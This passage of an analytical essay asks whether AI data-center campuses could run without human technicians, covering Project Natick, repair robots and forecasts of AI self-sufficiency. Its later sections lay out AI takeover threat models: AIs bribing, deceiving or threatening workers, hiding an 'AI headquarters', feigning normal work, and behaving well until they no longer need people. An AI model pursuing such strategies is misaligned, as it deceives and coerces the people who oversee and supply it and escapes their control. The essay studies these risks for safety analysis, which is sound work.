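Outsiders have mostly blamed the project's end on the difficulty of reaching the hardware. An expert quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* pointed out that people already complain about servicing servers in tanks of liquid on land. All About Industries' *Microsoft abandons the concept of reliable underwater data centers* suggests that Microsoft's interest moved from small sites near customers to large AI sites, where racks need continual work. While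 the project was still running, Cutler had dismissed the worry about servicing.

The need for upgrades may have mattered at least as much to Microsoft's decision. Teague and colleagues note that a new generation of GPUs arrives every 12 to 18 months, while a sealed vessel stays underwater for three to five years. A company competing to train the best model would rather replace its hardware than preserve it. An operator cut off from new GPUs would have to preserve what it had, so Microsoft's decision is weak evidence of whether sealing would suit a campus under embargo.

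The Chinese company Highlander still runs sealed data centers off Hainan. It added a second commercial module of about 400 servers in February 2025. The company hasn't disclosed which processors the servers use, so it isn't clear whether anyone has left a large group of GPUs untended on the seabed.

### Which repairs robots can do

Robots could let a campus do without technicians and still make repairs. Hong and colleagues built prototypes for one of the commonest jobs, fixing an optical link. Technicians at Microsoft usually work through the same steps:

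1. Pull the transceiver out, wait a few seconds and push it back in.
2. If the fault returns, clean the transceiver and the end of the fiber.
3. Replace the transceiver, then the cable.
4. Replace the network card or switch.

One prototype has a camera and a narrow gripper that slides between cables to pull out a single transceiver. Another separates the transceiver from its fiber, photographs both, cleans them and puts them back together, all in a few minutes. The second prototype can inspect a cable with eight fibers in under 30 seconds, faster than a trained person, but it signals for human help when it can't get the parts clean enough.

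Dense cabling and the variety of parts caused the most trouble. Microsoft uses dozens of transceiver designs, and the end that a robot has to grip varies in shape and stiffness. In November 2024, Hong and colleagues wrote that a data center able to maintain itself completely was "many years away." Robotics has advanced quickly since then, but Microsoft still describes its robots as technology under development.

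Meta has gone further by using robots in its working data centers. Most of the public detail comes from a 2026 WIRED report based on accounts from unnamed workers, which other outlets have summarized. Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres* (2026) reports that robots called tuggers already move heavy racks at sites including ones in Iowa and Virginia. Other robots have tracked inventory since at least 2023, though they reportedly struggle to get around corners.

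The table separates machines in regular use from those that companies are still testing. It includes Google's trials, described in DCD's *Google tests robots for managing data center hard drives and equipment*, and a Telescent machine that moves fiber connections between ports, which Data Center Post covered in March 2026.

| Task | Machine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moving racks | Tuggers at Meta | In use |
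| Tracking inventory | Mobile robots at Meta | In use |
| Switching fiber connections | Telescent's robotic cross-connect | Commercial product |
| Plugging in network cables | Two-armed Watney robots at Meta's Iowa campus | On trial since June 2025 |
| Reseating components | Wheeled ABB robots with arms at Meta's Ohio campus | On trial |
| Turning servers off and on | Kinova robotic arm at Meta | On trial |
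| Handling hard drives | Robots at Google | On trial |
| Reseating transceivers and cleaning fibers | Microsoft Research robots | Prototype |

Robots in regular use mostly carry or inspect things. Data Center Frontier's *How Robotics Is Re-Engineering Data Center Construction and Operations* (2026) similarly reports that operators in the wider industry use robots for patrols, environmental measurements and remote assistance. A fiber cross-connect can route traffic around a broken link but can't repair it.

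The robots Meta is testing also need people around them. According to tbreak, they work more slowly than technicians, stop to recharge, have trouble with cables on the floor, and need someone to open doors for them or guide them between buildings. Techstrong IT reports that Meta has decided they aren't ready for the extensive cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems. Those are recent AI racks, so the robots are weakest on the hardware that matters most to an AI campus.

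People therefore still do the dense cabling, lay new fiber, and replace GPU boards and power supplies. They also repair leaking coolant lines, pumps and chillers, diagnose faults the software can't, and maintain the robots. One Meta worker estimated that a successful cable-swapping robot could take over up to 80% of some colleagues' work, but a Meta spokesman said the company needs "more workers, not fewer."

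If robots could reliably reseat transceivers and clean fibers, control over technicians would provide less leverage. But even a robot as capable as a technician would need a working GPU to replace a dead one.

### Five years without a supplier

Cutler thought one advantage of Natick was its independence from suppliers. Manufacturers keep old parts in stock for years to honor warranties, and their customers pay for that. A sealed data center would never need a replacement drive, because better ones would be on sale by the time anyone opened it. Until then, a supplier's refusal to sell parts would not affect it.

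An AI campus could copy some of this on land. Nitrogen makes up most of the air and is cheap to separate, as Cutler pointed out. But people can't breathe it alone, so technicians would need air tanks to enter a nitrogen-filled hall. The operator would probably seal a hall this way only if it planned to leave the servers alone.

Nobody knows how much sealing would reduce failures in GPU servers. At IBM's average failure rate of 2% a month, an unrepaired cluster would lose 70% of its servers in five years. If sealing cut that rate to a third, the smallest reduction in Natick's range, the cluster would lose about 33%, and at one-eighth the rate it would lose 14%. An operator could cover losses of that size by installing extra servers at the start.

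This would make an embargo on parts or technicians much less effective during those five years. But Microsoft's engineers replaced nothing inside the vessel, and their plan depended on buying a complete new set of servers at the end. An operator following that plan would be most exposed to an embargo that began just before the purchase.

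## The debate over whether AI could do without people

Under Microsoft's plan for Natick, servers could go five years without repairs, but people still had to make the replacements. If AI systems can't make servers without people, an AI that attacked people would endanger its own supply of hardware. Writers on AI risk disagree about how much this dependence protects people and how long that protection will last.

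### Would killing everyone be suicide?

The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed all humans would probably doom itself. It was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who wrote in 2022 that losing to a powerful enough AI could look like everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict. Without people, the power plants would have no operators, and nobody would make the parts that keep them running. It estimates that GPUs last about five to seven years. The few companies that can make new ones rely partly on unwritten knowledge, which their engineers learn from one another on the job and which other firms have struggled to copy.

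A campus whose generators never stopped, as we have assumed, would avoid the power problem. In reality, the gas would probably run out soon, because people operate the wells and pipelines. The campus would also last much longer than seven years if the AI needed only a small part of it. With capable robots, the AI could salvage GPUs from other data centers.

AI Impacts answers four objections to its argument. One is that an AI might be able to work out how to do everything itself. AI Impacts replies that the AI couldn't be confident of that without practice, and if it killed everyone first, its future would depend on skills it had never tested. Another is that good robot hands would be enough. AI Impacts replies that most people have good hands and still can't make a chip.

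An AI could practice before it attacked, but people could much more easily notice it learning to run a chip factory than tell whether it was lying about its goals. AI Impacts worries that someone might ask an AI to prove it could rebuild itself, which would be dangerous.

An AI might instead force or persuade skilled workers to keep the factories going until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard, because the AI would need all the relevant workers across many countries to cooperate, not just a few it had picked.

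Finally, an AI might not care whether it survived. If it had long-term goals, it would care, because it could pursue them only while it was running. Without such goals, it would have less reason to seize the world's resources. AI Impacts concedes that some humans commit murder-suicide, so this possibility still deserves attention.

One reader of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, a post on the forum LessWrong (TAI is short for transformative AI), objected that it leaves out how an AI that wanted to solve these problems would approach them, and so misses "obvious partial mitigations." Readers suggested that the AI could keep some people working, find a simpler way to make chips, bargain for what it needed, or wait until automated industry gave it years to learn repairs. One of them expected even a greedy AI to keep some people around, possibly for generations, because that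 would be the fastest route to independence and take the fewest resources.

Another reader worried that a weaker AI might attack without considering maintenance and later find nobody left to do it. Its dependence on people wouldn't deter the attack, although it would eventually stop the AI.

AI Impacts makes a good case against sudden extinction, and most of these suggestions are consistent with it, since they involve keeping people alive until the AI can replace them. That would protect people's lives for a while, but it wouldn't necessarily give them leverage, because the AI might be able to force them to work.

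### Getting people to do the physical work

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considers a slower takeover in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines a huge number of AIs, each about as capable as a person working from a computer. If training the first one takes 10³⁰ calculations and running a copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, the computing used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for a year. That many copies would be equivalent to about 6% of the world's working-age population.

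These AIs would have no bodies, and people could in principle switch off their servers. Karnofsky replies that the AIs could operate robots remotely and get people to do the rest. They could make money from research or trading, then recruit allies with payments, lies, threats or promises of good treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy land for what he calls an "AI headquarters." Because a human would officially own it, the authorities might not realize what it was. The AIs could also stay on a company's servers while appearing to do its work.

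Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because people in civil wars and revolutions can start fighting quickly once they see a chance to win. By the time governments understood the threat, the headquarters might have enough weapons and human allies to make them hesitate to attack it.

Karnofsky's scenario weakens AI Impacts' answer about persuading skilled workers. If the economy is still running, an AI only needs someone to buy GPUs for it. The engineers who make them would work for their usual wages and never learn where the chips went, so the AI wouldn't have to persuade them. But the AI's headquarters would need outside suppliers as much as any other campus does. Karnofsky mentions that it could build factories, but he doesn't explain how they would make advanced chips.

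Software can already hire people for simple physical tasks. On RentAHuman, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) can pay people to collect a package or inspect a storefront. The site's page *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles of people for hire. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 listings from the site in February, the month the site opened. About a third came through channels meant for software, and the median pay was $25. The site labeled the employer as human in 300 of the 303 listings, including all those from the software channels, so workers couldn't reliably tell whether an AI was hiring them.

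Few AIs seem to be hiring on their own so far. *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo* (Parolari, 2026) cites an analysis of 779 listings, about 87% of which people had created. A person can also post through the software channels. One worker earned $70 for standing in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job," but a Hungarian artist had arranged the job. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) calls the site's success symbolic for now.

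Holding a sign also takes much less skill than replacing a GPU board. Still, the 303 listings drew almost 51,000 applications, so an AI with money could probably easily find people willing to work for a client they couldn't identify.

### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR proposes a milestone that would mark the end of AI's dependence on people. The milestone is a population of AI systems that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population includes the physical equipment it needs, such as chips, factories, power plants and robots.

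Doing without people is a much higher standard than keeping one campus running. The AIs would have to repair everything they relied on. To keep growing, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from them, and build more data centers and power plants. When a material ran short, they would have to find or invent a substitute.

Knowing how to do all this wouldn't be enough. If everyone died while people still ran the power plants and the AIs had few robots, the plants might fail before the AIs could take over. In the essay, which first appeared in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that little time would pass between AIs being able to do this work and actually doing it. She expects AI companies and chip factories to automate their work as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than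 a couple of years.

A later Planned Obsolescence post describes three milestones on the path to automation. Today, removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would stop its output entirely. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines could produce something without people, however slowly. At *parity*, removing the AIs would slow the sector more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, removing the people would increase output.

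Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy and wouldn't be shocked if it were already there. She expects AI to then speed up its own development until it can learn physical skills from far less data than it needs today. After that, she thinks, automating the production of AI would mainly require building enough robots and other machines for AI to operate.

### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, compared their forecasts in 2026. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee thinks the physical work will take much longer, and he gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

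Robot hands are one reason for the gap. Lee points out that a human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. Engineers have found this harder to reproduce than dancing. Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, added that a robot hand might not need a human sense of touch. Self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for the limits of their cameras, and a hand could also combine several kinds of sensors.

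Good robot hands may still be scarce. Li (2026) reports in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 2* that much of the humanoid robot industry is unprofitable even though production is growing, while upstream suppliers, especially makers of dexterous hands, are starting to do better. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them, perhaps with bigger knobs.

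Lee's other main concern about robots is durability. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, while a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery, and need repairs after a few days. Lee has also seen much simpler robots spread slowly. Six years before the interview, he watched delivery robots from the company Starship carry lunches around a university and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't that common.

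Lee expects that after someone builds a humanoid robot as capable as a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion that are affordable and easy to repair. Cotra asked whether it would be reasonable to extrapolate from production that was doubling every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing growth becomes predictable once it starts, but said that repairs would remain a separate problem.

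Production of today's less capable robots is growing fast. Shipments passed 22,000 in the first half of 2026 (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*). Morgan Stanley had raised its full-year forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). The table shows when the world would have 100 million working robots if manufacturers shipped 50,000 in 2026 and doubled shipments every year after that.

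| How long each robot works | Year the total reaches 100 million |
|---|---|
| It never breaks | 2036 |
| One year | 2037 |
| One week | 2043 |

Poor durability would delay the total by only a few years if production kept doubling. But customers would have to keep buying, and Lee doubts that anyone would pay for robots that go back to the factory every week. For most tasks, a company can already buy a simpler, sturdier robot that does 90% of the work and have a person bring it the parts. The calculation also assumes that the robots could do whatever the AIs needed, which today's models can't.

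Cotra and Lee also disagree about unwritten skill. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know small things such as which settings prevent a problem on a particular machine.

Cotra answers that chip factories can't keep up with demand for AI chips, so companies have a strong incentive to train AI on the jobs that limit production. She adds that AI may become good enough at learning that it could study the textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee isn't sure how much money this would make, since he suspects that factories have already automated most of their routine work and mainly need people when something goes wrong.

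Lee's example fits the sudden extinction that AI Impacts discusses better than it fits Cotra's forecast, in which AIs learn the work while the engineers are still there to correct them. Lee's experience with slow robot deployments is a better reason than his example to doubt that AI will take over every step from the quartz mine to the finished server within ten years.

Cotra and Lee would both change their forecasts if the number and quality of humanoid robots grew much faster or slower than they expect. Cotra would also count specialized machines that take over steps in chip factories or power plants. Lee thinks such machines could do 95% to 99% of a job and still leave the rest to a person. So far, the robots that Meta and Microsoft are testing in data centers fit his description.

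### How many people an AI would need

An AI could become much less dependent on people long before it could do without them. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population that needed only 1,000 unskilled workers, who would wear cameras and earpieces so the AI could tell them what to do. Lee agreed that an AI could run a society of willing workers this way at least a decade before robots could replace them affordably, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people.

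Cotra then suggested that millions of robots might do most of the physical work and leave only a few thousand jobs to people. Lee rejected that number too. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't. Other people have to climb telephone poles to replace fiber or move through crawl spaces to connect it. These jobs are too spread out for a small group in one place to do them all.

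Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain, count the people in it, and track how the number changes. If an AI needed only hundreds or thousands of people, it might be able to take over with a small group of coerced or willing collaborators.

The number of people an AI needs can differ from the number who could stop it. If ten million people do jobs that others could easily take over, none of them can stop the AI by quitting, but a technician who turns off the cooling pumps can shut down a building within minutes. As automation replaces workers, each remaining worker may be able to do more damage by refusing to work, but an AI would also have fewer people to bribe or threaten.

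Skilled workers are currently hard to replace. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* describes labor as a binding constraint on data centers, because developers can't wire, cool or commission them without electricians, pipefitters and technicians. A finished campus needs far fewer of these workers, so the shortage gives them more power to delay a new campus than to stop an existing one.

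### When dependence becomes leverage

Even if AI needs people for decades, suppliers can use that dependence against a dangerous campus only if they know about the danger. A pump manufacturer knows where its pumps go but not what the computers there are doing. If the AI were pretending to do normal work, as Karnofsky imagines, the operator might not know either.

AI Impacts suggests that suppliers might have a better chance of noticing preparations for independence. To prepare a campus to run for years without repairs, a buyer would have to order far more servers than it meant to use, which would be unusual. But few companies question a large sale, and the buyer could say it feared a shortage.

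Suppliers would also have to act together, since a campus needs only one willing seller. Competitors who jointly refuse a customer may violate American antitrust law. A government could solve both problems within its own territory by ordering suppliers not to sell. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so governments can make chip companies turn down willing buyers, although smugglers have moved some chips. Other methods need little coordination. For example, a single court order cut off the water used for construction at Project Jupiter.

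An embargo on parts would also have to start early, because an unrepaired cluster loses capacity slowly. The best argument for such a slow measure is that the threat alone could be a sufficient deterrent. An AI with long-term goals would have a reason to avoid provoking its suppliers, just as it would have a reason not to kill them. But the threat weakens as robots improve. An AI that expected to be self-sufficient in two years could behave well until then, or store enough parts to last that long. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly describes the need for human workers as a temporary restraint.

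Suppliers and workers might also cooperate for money. Paying 1,000 essential workers $1 million each would take a tenth or less of a gigawatt campus's yearly revenue. Some would refuse, but others could take their places, and the AI might threaten people who turned down the money. It could also deceive workers by hiring them through a company that looked ordinary. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have caught 52 suspicious listings on RentAHuman with one false alarm. But those rules are meant to detect abuses such as fraud, and a request to replace a broken power supply would look harmless.

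The campus also depends on people to earn and spend money. It earns revenue only while customers can reach it, and it can spend most of that revenue only while banks process its payments. If the authorities cut its fiber and froze its accounts, it would have to rely on cryptocurrency, stored goods and help from its allies. Threats against workers also become harder to keep secret as more workers are threatened, so the number in Cotra's estimate, tens of millions, gives them some protection.

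The campus's owners will usually be on the other side of the dispute. They have billions of dollars at stake, so they are likely to offer higher prices, sue, or look for other suppliers. If they had lost control of the AI, they would probably want help stopping it and could ask their suppliers to cut them off. A campus would be much harder to stop if its owners didn't believe the warnings or were profiting from what the AI did. Suppliers would then be fighting a rich company with enforceable contracts, and they might have to prove in court that the danger was real.

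Withholding a campus's supplies could also hurt the public. If hospitals, banks and utilities depended on the campus, shutting it down could cause harm within hours. In Cotra's farming example, removing the people would cut the harvest by 100%, while removing the machines would probably cut it by well over 90%. When each side needs the other this much, the side that can wait longer has the advantage in a standoff. A campus could easily outlast its customers if it lost only its supply of spare parts, but not if it lost its cooling.

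The best reply is that people could stop one campus without giving up AI altogether. Its customers could move to another, and governments could require essential services to arrange a backup in advance. This would work only if the other campuses had spare capacity and their AIs weren't part of the problem. In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs at many companies cooperate against people, so switching suppliers wouldn't help.

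Cotra raises a different problem in her January essay. AIs might take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on people for key physical tasks. Human rulers have always depended on farmers and soldiers, most of whom had little say in how they were ruled. An AI in control could reward obedient workers, watch the rest for signs of a strike, and make sure no small group could shut down anything vital.

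Workers have sometimes won concessions from governments that had similar advantages. In August 1980, strikes at Polish shipyards forced the communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity. The government imposed martial law 16 months later and jailed many of the union's leaders, but it still needed the workers, and in 1989 it agreed to negotiate with Solidarity again. An AI close to self-sufficiency, however, might need its workers for only a few more years.
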